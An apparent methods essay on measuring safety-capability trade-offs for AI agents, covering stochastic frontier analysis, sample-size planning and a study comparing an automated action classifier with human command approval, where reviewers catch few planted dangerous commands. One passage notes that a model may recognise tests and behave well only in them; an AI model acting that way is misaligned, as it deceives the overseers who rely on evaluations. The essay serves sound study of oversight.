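Rerunning the same test measures how much an agent's score varies between runs, but not how much it depends on which questions were chosen. That is enough for someone who cares only about those particular questions, but a company whose agent will face new tickets next month needs to account for both sources of variation.

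Across many benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when two models answer the same questions, so averaging several runs helps a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing or averaging. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. The guardrail reruns suggest the reverse pattern. Their results varied little between runs, so more runs of the same 52 cases would add little. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, and safety tests may behave differently.

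The reruns would be more informative with results for each case. Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each and estimated prediction noise both from the spread of the five total scores and from the spread of answers within each question. The first estimate had about 500 times the variance of the second. Three identical totals are therefore a very rough measure of how much an agent varies.

Safety scores also vary by chance, which moves configurations sideways on the plot. In the imaginary coding study, a configuration counts toward the frontier at 90% safety if at least 54 of its 60 trap tasks end safely. A configuration with a true safety of 85% would reach that level by luck about 18% of the time. If it also performs well, the frontier will overstate the performance achievable at 90% safety.

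### Stochastic frontier analysis

SFA allows a score to be above or below the frontier by chance. *Recent Advances in Causal Analysis of the Stochastic Frontier Model* (2026) gives the standard model, which for agents would be

**Yᵢ = F(Sᵢ, Rᵢ) + vᵢ − uᵢ**

Here Yᵢ is the performance of configuration i, and F is a frontier for which the analyst chooses a general form, such as a straight line or a curve. The noise vᵢ can be positive or negative and averages zero. The inefficiency uᵢ is never negative.

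The data contain only the combined residual ε = v − u for each configuration, so the model separates the two parts by their shapes. Noise spreads scores evenly around the frontier, while inefficiency only pulls them down and makes the lower tail longer. The usual assumption is that noise is normal and inefficiency is half-normal, meaning that u is the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero. Most configurations are then close to the frontier and a few are far below it. Let σᵥ and σᵤ be the scales of noise and inefficiency, with σ² = σᵥ² + σᵤ² and λ = σᵤ/σᵥ. The textbook chapter *Frontier and Efficiency Analysis* gives the density of the residual as

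**f(ε) = (2/σ) · φ(ε/σ) · Φ(−ελ/σ)**

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. Software then searches for the frontier and the two scales that make the observed scores most probable.

The next step is to infer each configuration's inefficiency from its residual. Given ε, the possible values of u follow a normal distribution cut off at zero. Before the cut, its centre is μ\* = −εσᵤ²/σ² and its standard deviation is σ\* = σᵤσᵥ/σ. Economists usually take the mean after the cut:

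**E(u | ε) = μ\* + σ\* · φ(μ\*/σ\*) / Φ(μ\*/σ\*)**

Suppose the estimated frontier is at 90%, with σᵥ = 4 points and σᵤ = 6 points. The table compares SFA with FDH for three invented configurations with the same safety and resources.

| Score | Residual | Inefficiency under SFA | Inefficiency under FDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | +4 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 80% | −10 | 7.1 | 14 |

Under free disposal hull (FDH), the weakest configuration falls 14 points short of the luckiest score. Stochastic frontier analysis (SFA) places it 10 points below the frontier and attributes about 7 of those points to inefficiency and the rest to chance. SFA also estimates a small amount of inefficiency for the best configuration, because it may have been both lucky and slightly inefficient.

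These estimates depend on the assumed distributions. *Model Uncertainty under Non-Gaussian Errors* (2026) uses an exponential distribution for inefficiency instead of a half-normal one, and an analyst should at least check whether this changes the ranking. Even with the right distributions, separating noise from inefficiency takes a lot of data. *Frontier and Efficiency Analysis* simulates 400 firms, and few companies could test that many configurations. The true noise and inefficiency scales in the simulation are 0.20 and 0.45, but the fitted model estimates them as 0.237 and 0.393.

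SFA is also least reliable when inefficiency is small. If the residuals happen to have a longer upper tail, the estimated inefficiency falls to zero for every unit. *Binary Endogenous Treatment in Stochastic Frontier Models* (2023) assumes that inefficiency varies between units, because otherwise the standard methods for estimating the model and its errors fail. The eight identical configurations violate this assumption, so SFA might correctly find no inefficiency in their scores, but its usual error bars would be invalid.

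### What repeated runs add

Researchers can measure the noise in an agent's scores directly, instead of inferring it from the shape of the residuals, because the agent can attempt the same task again from a fresh copy of the repository. A hospital can't repeat a year in this way. Suppose the scores of comparable configurations have a variance of 25 and the measured noise has a variance of 16. The remaining variance of 9 reflects real differences between the configurations, with a standard deviation of 3 points. For the eight identical configurations, noise would account for roughly all of the variance.

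Economists have used repeated observations in a similar way since the 1980s. According to *Frontier and Efficiency Analysis*, Schmidt and Sickles showed in 1984 that if a firm's inefficiency stays constant over time, an analyst can identify it from the firm's repeated results without assuming anything about its distribution. The analyst compares each firm's average with the best average. Constant inefficiency is a doubtful assumption for a firm over ten years but a reasonable one for a fixed version of an agent. The best average still benefits from some luck. Additional runs reduce that luck, but only new tasks reduce the part that comes from the choice of tasks.

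A closer model for agents comes from global health, where researchers often know the sampling error of each country's data. Zheng, Worku and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis*, add these known errors to SFA and replace the fixed formula for the frontier with a flexible curve that can be required to rise or bend in one direction. They estimate inefficiency by its most probable value:

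**û = max(0, −ε · σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σᵢ² + γ))**

where σᵢ is the known standard error of unit i and γ is the variance of any other noise. With σᵤ = 6 and γ = 0, a configuration 10 points below the frontier has an estimated inefficiency of 6.9 points if its standard error is 4. If a test with 500 tasks reduces the standard error to 1.3, the estimate rises to 9.5. A poor result on a short test therefore counts for less than the same result on a long one.

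The standard error of a success rate depends on the rate itself. With 52 tasks, it is 5.5 points at 80% and 1.9 at 98%. For a configuration that completes every task, the estimated standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that its true success rate is known exactly. It would be better to model the number of completed tasks as a binomial count and subtract inefficiency from the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), so that no predicted rate can exceed 100%. An inefficiency of 0.5 on this scale lowers a 90% success rate by 5.5 points but a 60% rate by 12.4, so the results should be converted back to percentage points before anyone calculates a frontier cost. The model should also include a term for the difficulty of each task, since every configuration faces the same tasks. This is a proposed adaptation of SFA, not an established method for agents.

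### Frontiers that discount extreme scores

Like FDH, the order-m frontier doesn't assume a formula for the frontier's shape, but it compares each configuration with a less extreme standard than the best score. This standard is the average best score among m configurations drawn at random from those that are at least as safe as the one being assessed and use no more resources. As m increases, the order-m frontier approaches the FDH frontier. A configuration can score above the order-m frontier, so one unusually high score has limited influence on how the others are assessed.

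Six configurations in the guardrail data, including SafePred itself, are at least as safe as SafePred. They completed 35, 40, 42, 47, 47 and 47 benign cases. The best of three drawn with replacement (m = 3) completes 46.3 cases on average, or 89.0%. SafePred's inefficiency is then 21.7 points, compared with 23.1 under FDH. The change is small because three guardrails share the best score.

A quantile frontier uses a chosen percentile instead. At the 90% level, a configuration is on the frontier if only 10% of eligible rivals do better. With six eligible configurations, the 90th percentile is the best score, so this method needs far more data. Simar and Wilson suggest trying values of m such as 25, 50 and 100 and checking how many observations remain above the frontier. This also assumes a large sample.

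Both methods reduce the influence of extreme scores but do not remove noise. For the eight identical configurations, an order-3 frontier would still show an average inefficiency of about 3 points. An order-3 frontier can also rise as the safety requirement becomes stricter, because weak configurations drop out of the comparison. In the guardrail data, it rises from 89.0% at SafePred's safety level to 90.4% at DreamGuard's. The difference between two points on this frontier therefore does not measure how much capability must be given up for more safety, and the method is better suited to checking individual inefficiency estimates.

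Outliers sometimes come from errors in the data. Zheng and colleagues used World Bank figures in which some countries combined very low income with high life expectancy, an error the World Bank later corrected. The DEA frontier passed above these false points and was nearly flat, as though income made no difference to life expectancy. Leaving out the 3% of observations that fitted worst gave a sensible curve. With agents, a faulty scoring script could have the same effect, but an unusually good configuration could also look like an error, so someone should inspect its runs before excluding it.

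### Confidence intervals at a boundary

The ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the sample with replacement and repeating the calculation, fails for FDH and DEA frontiers. A redrawn set of configurations can't contain a score above the original best, and when the sample is large, it includes that best score about 63% of the time. Most redraws therefore give the same frontier at that point, while the true frontier is almost certainly somewhere else. Simar and Wilson point out that this bootstrap is inconsistent, so even an unlimited sample would not fix the problem.

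Subsampling draws fewer configurations than the original sample contains. If a study has 100 configurations and each redraw takes 20 with replacement, the best one appears in only 18% of redraws, and the frontier varies much as it would between real samples of that size. The analyst then uses the known rate at which the estimator's error shrinks to scale this variation down to the full sample. The results depend heavily on the subsample size. Simar and Wilson recommend choosing the size with a data-based algorithm, and the best size is often well below half the sample.

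This procedure measures the uncertainty from untested configurations and assumes scores contain no noise. The analyst can measure the effect of chance in the tasks by redrawing tasks instead, keeping all configurations' results on each task together. Redrawing tasks does not remove the advantage of the luckiest configuration. The average frontier across redraws is at least as high as the original estimate, which was already too high.

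A simple remedy is to choose the best configuration on half of the tasks and score it on the other half. In the eight-configuration example, the chosen configuration's score on the second half averages 90%, which is the correct value. However, using fewer tasks for scoring raises the standard error from 4.2 points with 52 tasks to 5.9 with 26. The first half may also select a configuration that is not the best, which makes the estimate too low on average.

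Splitting the data can't validate a prediction about a configuration that nobody has run. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model fits the available data accurately but has the wrong form. Even with sample splitting, the treatment chosen using the model appears to do about as well as the best possible one, but its actual outcome is zero. If a fitted frontier predicts high performance at an untested safety level, the company has to build a configuration at that level and test it.

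### Whether to model the noise

Simar and Wilson prefer methods that assume little about the frontier's shape. They object that all of conventional SFA's inferences are invalid if the assumed formula or distribution is wrong. More data then makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. They note that researchers seldom test the most common formula, the translog (a quadratic in logarithms), and often reject it when they do.

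Supporters of SFA reply that ignoring noise is also an assumption. *Stochastic Frontier Analysis with Generalized Errors* (2020) argues that because SFA models uncertainty explicitly, researchers can estimate the whole distribution of inefficiency and test one specification against another. It proposes using more flexible distributions and averaging over several models, which reduces dependence on any single model.

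Simulations by Zheng and colleagues support both sides. They generated about 200 observations from a known frontier and measured how far each method's estimate was from that frontier.

| Simulated data | DEA | SFA | Zheng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise for all units | 0.017 | 0.051 | 0.002 |
| Noise that varies with the input | 0.339 | 0.163 | 0.004 |
| Small noise for two-thirds, large for the rest | 1.088 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
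| The same, with 12.5% outliers | 62.544 | 0.408 | 0.930, or 0.001 without the worst-fitting points |

In the first row, SFA does worse than DEA because it uses the wrong formula for the frontier, as Simar and Wilson warn. In the other rows, DEA does much worse because a few noisy scores pull its frontier up. The third method does best partly because it uses the true standard errors, and its developers designed the simulations.

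For agents, the case for modelling noise is stronger than for most firms. FDH and DEA assume that every observation is attainable. A bank's recorded output was attainable because the bank produced it. But an agent that completes 50 of 52 tasks may have an expected success rate of only 90%, and expected performance is what the company will get over time. The objection to SFA is also weaker, since repeated runs and known task counts replace much of what it would otherwise assume about noise. The shape of the frontier remains a real problem, and flexible curves help only if there are enough configurations to fit them. (Simar and Wilson also describe recent methods that combine noise with an almost unrestricted frontier, including one for several outputs.)

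### Matching the estimator to the data

The first step is to compare the standard errors with the gaps between configurations. The choice of method then depends mostly on the number of configurations and whether the study recorded results for each task.

| Data | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Few configurations, with errors much smaller than the gaps between them | FDH on average scores, or DEA if the company can mix configurations; paired standard errors for the main comparisons |
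| Few configurations, with errors as large as the gaps | Paired comparisons of configurations chosen in advance; no precise frontier cost |
| Many configurations, with task-level results or repeated runs | SFA with measured noise, a flexible frontier and binomial counts |
| Many configurations, with one total score each | SFA with standard errors calculated from the number of tasks; a check with other distributions of inefficiency |
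| Many configurations, with little noise but possible scoring errors | Order-m or quantile frontiers, after inspecting the extreme cases |
| Many configurations, with negligible noise and reliable scores | FDH or DEA, with confidence intervals from subsampling |

If SafePred and DreamGuard failed on mostly the same cases, the guardrail experiment belongs in the first row for SafePred's inefficiency. It belongs in the second row for the frontier cost. The 3.85-point estimate should therefore come with its interval, and the question of whether DreamGuard or TS-Guard is safer should remain open.

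## Planning how many configurations and runs to collect

A frontier study has two sample sizes. The number of configurations determines how close the estimated frontier can come to the true one, since the best configuration may be one that nobody built. The number of runs per configuration determines how precisely researchers can place each point. More of one doesn't make up for too little of the other. For example, a thousand runs of a badly built agent measure its performance precisely but don't show how well a better agent would perform. The *DreamGuard* experiment had too few of both, with eight configurations and 52 benign cases.

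### How many inputs and outputs a study can afford

As the number of configurations n grows, the typical error of the estimated frontier shrinks in proportion to n^(−κ). κ is 1/2 for a correctly specified regression, but Simar and Wilson show that for a frontier it depends on d, the total number of inputs and outputs. κ is 1/d under FDH and 2/(d + 1) under DEA with variable returns. Halving the error of an FDH frontier therefore takes 8 times as many configurations when d is 3, and 32 times as many when d is 5.

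The same rates give an effective sample size, the number of observations with which a correctly specified regression would have an error of the same order:

**m ≈ n^(2κ)**

With five inputs and outputs in total, an FDH estimate from 1,000 observations has the same order of error as a parametric estimate from about 16. The table applies the formula to sample sizes that an agent study might reach.

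| Inputs plus outputs | 50 configurations, FDH | 50 configurations, DEA | 200 configurations, FDH | 200 configurations, DEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 184 | 200 | 1,170 |
| 3 | 14 | 50 | 34 | 200 |
| 4 | 7 | 23 | 14 | 69 |
| 5 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 34 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the DEA columns apply only if mixtures of configurations are attainable. If they aren't, DEA converges to the wrong frontier. The earlier rule of thumb, at least twice as many units as inputs and outputs combined, looks very weak by this standard. With four inputs and outputs in total, it would allow eight configurations, equivalent to about three under FDH.

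A study with around 50 configurations can estimate a frontier over performance, safety and only one resource, so it should cap the other resources or merge them. Simar and Wilson suggest combining highly correlated inputs, and computing resources are often highly correlated. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy, delay and energy use of language-model set-ups on five software tasks. It found a correlation of 0.987 between energy and delay on a logarithmic scale, so one column could represent both. Dollars and reviewer minutes are poor candidates for merging because many oversight mechanisms reduce one by increasing the other.

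### Designed configurations

The convergence rates require configurations to be independent random draws from a population that is reasonably dense right up to the frontier. Simar and Wilson note that convergence is slower if the population thins out there. Agent configurations satisfy neither assumption very well. Engineers choose them, four thresholds of one guardrail give four closely related configurations, and most arbitrary combinations of settings probably fall well short of the frontier.

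The violation is partly an advantage, because a researcher can build configurations wherever the frontier is poorly known, while an economist has to take the hospitals that exist. But confidence intervals based on resampling configurations lose their usual meaning, because the configurations were not sampled from a population. The result is then the frontier of the tested family, and the study can measure only the uncertainty from tasks and runs. A researcher who also wants intervals for untested configurations could draw some of the settings at random from the admissible range, which at least defines a population.

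A good design crosses the factors, so that every model runs in every scaffold with every kind of oversight. Suppose the software company from the earlier sections has two models and two scaffolds. It tests a rule-based guardrail, a second-model guardrail and human approval, each at four thresholds, and adds one unrestricted baseline for each pairing of model and scaffold. That makes 2 × 2 × (3 × 4 + 1) = 52 configurations, or 26 for each model's frontier. If the frontier covers performance, safety and one resource, FDH estimates it from those 26 about as precisely as it would estimate a frontier of performance and safety alone from 9. If the company caps all resources, only performance and safety remain, and it gets the full precision of 26 configurations.

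The thresholds matter because a guardrail at its default setting gives only one point on the frontier, and a comparison of two defaults may just compare a strict setting with a lax one. Measuring performance requires separate runs at each threshold, because an agent whose command is blocked does something else next. Counting the dangerous actions caught in a fixed log is cheaper, since it only requires recording the guardrail's risk scores once and working out afterwards what each threshold would have blocked.

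Testing every combination of settings can be expensive, and a partial design may be enough for screening. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components, for a total of 118 configurations across models and benchmarks. A model that added up the components' separate effects explained 91.6% of the variance in scores. If oversight settings behave similarly, results from a fraction of the combinations could predict the rest fairly well. But the frontier depends on the best combinations, where prediction errors matter most, so the company still has to run the ones that look best.

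### Baselines tuned with equal effort

The unrestricted baselines should get as much tuning as the guarded agents, and "unrestricted" shouldn't mean that every component is switched on. In one test in *More Is Not Always Better*, which used a small model, adding any component to the best scaffold lowered performance. Prompts can matter even more. Astekin and colleagues found that changing only the prompt strategy could move log-parsing accuracy from 3.4% to 54.3%.

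Guarded and unguarded agents must also share a scaffold. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) simulated markets in which software agents traded with each other. The guardrail's apparent effect changed sharply when guarded and unguarded agents used the same format for offers and the same rule for choosing among them, and for the 3-billion-parameter model it reversed. A sensible rule is to give every build, including the baselines, the same number of tuning runs and to publish that number.

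### How many runs

A single run can be misleading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a change that seemed to raise the score on one task by 0.300, but in repeat comparisons both configurations scored 0.800 every time. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between configurations explain only 46.1% of the variance in scores, even among genuine attempts. The rest is variation between runs of the same configuration, so the reliability of one run is 0.46. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, three runs would raise it to 0.72 and five to 0.81. Across the four tasks in that study, 42% of the combinations finished in some runs but not in others, so a protocol also needs a rule, set in advance, for scoring unfinished runs.

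Detecting a true difference δ between two configurations with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 15.7 × σ²/δ² runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found a median σ of 1.5 percentage points between runs of a benchmark. At that σ, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each configuration, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Runs of a single task vary much more. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which studied coding agents on one task, estimates that detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version and telling the agents apart takes 39 to 113.

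These calculations apply to a fixed set of tasks. To allow for the choice of tasks as well, suppose a study runs each of T tasks K times under both configurations. The squared standard error of the difference is then

**SE² = (A + B/K) / T**

Here A is the variance across tasks in the true difference between the configurations, and B is the variance from rerunning both on the same task. Suppose A is 0.04, which is a standard deviation of 20 points, and B is 0.20.

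| Harmless tasks | Runs per task | Runs per configuration | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 9.7 points |
| 200 | 4 | 800 | 5.9 points |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 4.9 points |
| 800 | 4 | 3,200 | 3.0 points |

For the same number of runs, new tasks always help at least as much as repeats. Repeats are still useful because good tasks take time to write and because estimating B requires some repeats.

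### What published sample sizes can detect

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) compared its own guardrail system with eight other defences and with no guardrail. It tested each of three agent models on 6,615 adversarial and 1,850 benign cases from six benchmarks, which is a large test for this kind of research. The table gives five of the ten results for GPT-5.6-Terra, with 95% margins of error.

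| Defence | Successful attacks | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% ± 1.1 | 50.0% ± 2.1 |
| Sandwich (reinforces the task instructions) | 26.3% ± 1.1 | 50.1% ± 2.2 |
| LlamaFirewall | 22.1% ± 1.0 | 48.5% ± 2.1 |
| AgentDoG | 13.0% ± 0.8 | 25.5% ± 1.8 |
| MAS-Guard | 4.8% ± 0.5 | 48.4% ± 2.1 |

The sample is easily large enough to show that MAS-Guard stops most attacks. It also shows that AgentDoG is inefficient on these benchmarks, since MAS-Guard is safer and has 22.9 points more utility. MAS-Guard's utility is 1.6 points below the unguarded agent's, but this difference is uncertain. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the loss runs from about −1.4 to 4.6 points, and the test had an 80% chance of detecting a loss only if it was at least 4.2 points. Detecting a loss of 1.6 points would take roughly 13,000 benign cases. Paired results for each case would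 reduce that number, perhaps by a lot. The frontier's shape is also uncertain, because Sandwich nominally dominates the unguarded agent by only 0.8 points of safety and 0.1 points of utility.

Kachuee and colleagues accept a guardrail if its utility is at or above the lower bound of the unguarded agent's 95% interval. This test is easier to pass with a smaller sample. ACIArena, a benchmark of agent teams, has only 99 benign cases, and the unguarded agent's utility on it is 80.8% ± 8.8, so a guardrail could lose almost nine points and still pass. The study has 3.6 times as many adversarial cases as benign ones. To estimate the utility lost along the frontier, it would be better to have more benign cases than adversarial ones, because guardrails tend to change safety a lot and utility only a little.

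Gringras planned for this kind of limit. His scaffold study used about 2,500 cases for most pairings of model and scaffold, spread over four benchmarks, and had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 5.8 points within one benchmark. That is enough to find a harmful scaffold, but it would miss many of the smaller losses that are plausible between configurations on the frontier.

### A budget

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), the largest public exercise of a similar kind, ran agents built on 9 models through 9 benchmarks. The 21,730 task attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The average cost of one pass through a benchmark ranged from $13 for the cheapest benchmark to $452 for the most expensive.

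At $1.84 per attempt, running all 52 of the company's configurations three times on each of its 200 harmless tasks and 60 trap tasks would cost about $75,000. The company can learn more for less money by running them in stages.

| Stage | Plan | Attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 16 builds, 500 practice attempts each | 8,000 | $14,700 |
| Screening | 52 configurations, 260 tasks, once | 13,520 | $24,900 |
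| Final runs | 12 best candidates, 260 tasks, four times | 12,480 | $23,000 |
| Total | | 34,000 | $62,600 |

A build combines one model, one scaffold and at most one kind of oversight. Because a configuration can pass screening partly by luck, the company should draw the frontier using only the final runs, which should ideally use new tasks.

Under the assumptions above, the final runs can detect a performance difference of about six points. Detecting a three-point difference would take 800 harmless tasks, and the final stage alone would then cost about $76,000. The safety estimates are less precise. With 60 trap tasks run once, a configuration at 90% safety has a margin of error of about ±8 points, so neighbouring thresholds will often appear in the wrong order. Any extra budget should probably go to more trap tasks first.

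Human approval requires reviewers' time as well as computing. If each attempt takes an average of one minute to review and four of the twelve finalists use human approval, the three stages need about 172 hours of review, more than four weeks' work for one person. Replacing the reviewers with a language model would remove the fatigue and haste that the study needs to measure.

### What the largest leaderboard lacks

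The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports accuracy and cost for 142 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, but it can't supply a safety-capability frontier. It doesn't vary oversight, and its published evidence on unsafe actions in customer service consists of eight examples, such as an agent that booked a flight with the wrong credit card, with no rates by configuration. All eight come from a scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues excluded from their main results after discovering that its instructions contained questions from the test.

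Researchers could in principle rescore the logs for harm. When people checked flags from the leaderboard's automated log reader, 87% to 100% were correct, but the checks didn't measure how much it missed. Most combinations have only one run because repeats were too expensive.

The public website for Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard now lists 26,597 attempts, but it has stopped adding new models while the team works on reliability. In the first large study from that work, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times with 15 models and did report violations by severity. But each benchmark had a single scaffold, a language model judged the violations, and oversight again stayed the same.

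### Deployment logs

A company that already uses agents has logs of thousands of real tasks at no extra cost. Comparisons based on these logs can be biased because users choose their own oversight, and sensible users are more careful when the task is dangerous. In the invented log below, approval prompts halve the risk of harm on every kind of task.

| Task type | With approval: tasks | Harms | Without approval: tasks | Harms |
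|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,600 | 16 | 400 | 8 |
| Ordinary | 800 | 0.4 | 7,200 | 7.2 |
| All | 2,400 | 16.4 (0.68%) | 7,600 | 15.2 (0.20%) |

(Harm counts are expected values.) In the totals, tasks with approval are more than three times as likely to end in harm. An analyst could correct this by comparing tasks of similar risk, but only if the log records what made a task risky, and users often act on knowledge that isn't in the log. People who approve each command are also more likely to notice the damage, so harm is detected unevenly.

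The problem is worse when harm is rare. Suppose oversight cuts the harm rate from 0.1% of tasks to 0.05%. Even with random assignment, you would need about 47,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

Logs are better for measuring things that an experiment has to assume, such as the mix of tasks, the share that are dangerous, and how long reviewers take late in the day. The company can also improve the logs by randomly assigning oversight settings from among those it already considers safe enough. Users then no longer choose the setting, and the data still comes from real tasks.

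### When no harm occurs

If a configuration's true harm rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without harm is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper 95% limit

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate networks, uses it to set the sample size. A configuration needs around 300 runs without damage to support a claim that its damage rate is below 1%. One harmful run raises the requirement to about 470, and two raise it to about 630. Accepting lower confidence requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies in simulation, needs 45 failure-free episodes to establish a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

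Trap tasks reduce the number of runs needed. If a configuration gets through all 60 without harm, the upper limit on its rate of harm is about 5% of dangerous tasks. If 1% of the company's real tasks are dangerous, that is 0.05% of all tasks. Supporting the same limit with ordinary logs would take 6,000 tasks without harm. The estimate from trap tasks depends on their being a fair sample of the real dangers, which is hard to check.

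Repeats of the same task aren't fully independent runs. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 customer-service tasks, five times each. If an agent committed no violations in those 130 runs, the rule would give an upper limit of 2.3% on its violation rate. But if the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, there are only 26 independent observations, and the limit is 11%.

Some risks are too rare for any practical test to rule out. American aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and by the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any scoring rule and any maximum number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a result of zero harm isn't informative evidence of safety. The problem is worse if a model recognises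 tests and behaves well in them, because more runs then mostly measure its behaviour under test.

### What a reusable dataset contains

A reported zero is hard to use without knowing what was counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report such results. In one result, OpenAI counted repeated attempts at a single task. In another, Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In a third, Google made between 5 and 30 attempts per challenge, depending on its difficulty. These counts can't be used interchangeably in the rule of three.

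Safety outcomes need at least three categories. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, separates safe actions, unsafe actions and cases where the agent did nothing useful. If a dataset records only whether harm occurred, an agent that can't find the right button looks as safe as one that makes the right choice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting prohibited actions that the agent attempted and oversight blocked, along with the severity of errors and the completeness of each run's record.

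For estimating a frontier, the dataset should have one row per run instead of one per configuration, with these fields:

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Dated model version, provider, scaffold code, permissions, guardrail and threshold | Rebuilding the configuration and assigning it to the right frontier |
| Task identifier, and whether the task is harmless or a trap | Paired comparisons and separate scores for performance and safety |
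| Run number, date and random seed | Measuring variation between runs |
| Task result: completed, failed, refused, unfinished or stopped by a technical fault | Separating the agent's failures from those of the test equipment |
| Safety result: safe, unsafe or no useful action | Separating good choices from incapacity |
| Dangerous actions proposed, blocked and carried out, with severity | Calculating any of the usual safety measures |
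| Tokens by type, dollars, reviewer minutes and waiting time | Recalculating costs when prices change |
| Tuning runs for each build, including the baselines | Judging whether the comparison was fair |
| How researchers chose the configurations, including those they dropped | Allowing for selection |
| Scoring method and its known error rates | Correcting or repeating the scores |

The provider belongs in the first field because a model's name doesn't always identify which model was run. Kapoor and colleagues found that one company replaced a model but kept its name, and that a service that routes requests to several providers could serve the same model at different numerical precision from one call to the next. Technical faults need their own category because an agent that hits a provider's usage limit may fail silently, and the test then records the failure as a wrong answer.

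Full logs are worth publishing too, but future agents may find benchmark answers in them. In eight cases on one of the leaderboard's web benchmarks, agents came across the correct answer online. Princeton University therefore encrypts its logs to keep out automated web scrapers and supplies a script so researchers can decrypt them.

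## Telling a real trade-off from a badly built configuration

A dataset of this kind shows how many tasks a guarded agent loses compared with an unrestricted one, but not whether the safety requirement makes the loss unavoidable or a better build would recover it. Splitting the loss at the estimated frontier answers this only partly, because the best guarded configuration in the sample may itself be badly built.

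Five tests help find the cause of a gap too large to be due to chance. The first uses data the company already has, while the others need new runs or someone to read logs.

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| With the same model and tasks, does another configuration dominate this one? | The company can avoid the loss, if it has measured everything it cares about | The configuration is on the frontier, or nobody has built a better one yet |
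| Does the gap survive retuning of thresholds and prompts? | The settings are not the main cause | The configuration was badly tuned |
| Does replacing one component close the gap? | That component was at fault | The cause is another component or the safety requirement |
| Does the gap recur with other models? | The cause is probably the oversight design or the safety requirement | This model and this kind of oversight work badly together |
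| Did the lost tasks need the forbidden action itself? | The loss is a real trade-off under the current rule | The guardrail blocked them wrongly, or the agent missed a safe route |

### Approving every command

In August 2026 Anthropic began making Claude Code, its coding agent, use a classifier to check actions by default instead of asking the user to approve each one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the evidence for the change. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

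Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a special test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval never ran the command. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to fill in the whole two-by-two table of outcomes.

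| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both the check and human review would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than with the check alone. People stopped about 5% of the commands that the check allowed, so they were a poor backup for it.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had used a model to reach a similar conclusion about reviewer fatigue, whereas this evidence comes from real people. Part of the drop may reflect who reaches 50 prompts rather than fatigue, since testers who click through quickly are more likely to get that far.

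Approving every command looks dominated because it stops far fewer dangerous commands and takes much more human attention, with no sign of better performance. Among Team and Enterprise adopters, users of the automated check ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). The check may have caused only part of that difference, because these users chose it themselves and the busiest developers have the most to gain from fewer interruptions. Approval would still be dominated if the check didn't increase output, as long as it didn't reduce it. The experiment doesn't show whether the check reduces output, because it planted only dangerous commands and so didn't measure how often the check blocks harmless ones. The check also uses a few extra tokens per action, so strictly speaking, approval is dominated only if the company caps computing instead of counting every token.

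Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. These are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing them would be misleading if the system flags the two kinds of session at different rates.

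Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a mistake and knew less about what a command might damage. Still, users of the real product approve 97% of permission prompts, which is consistent with inattention, although most of those prompts are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so the problems with asking people to approve every command don't show that human review fails in general.

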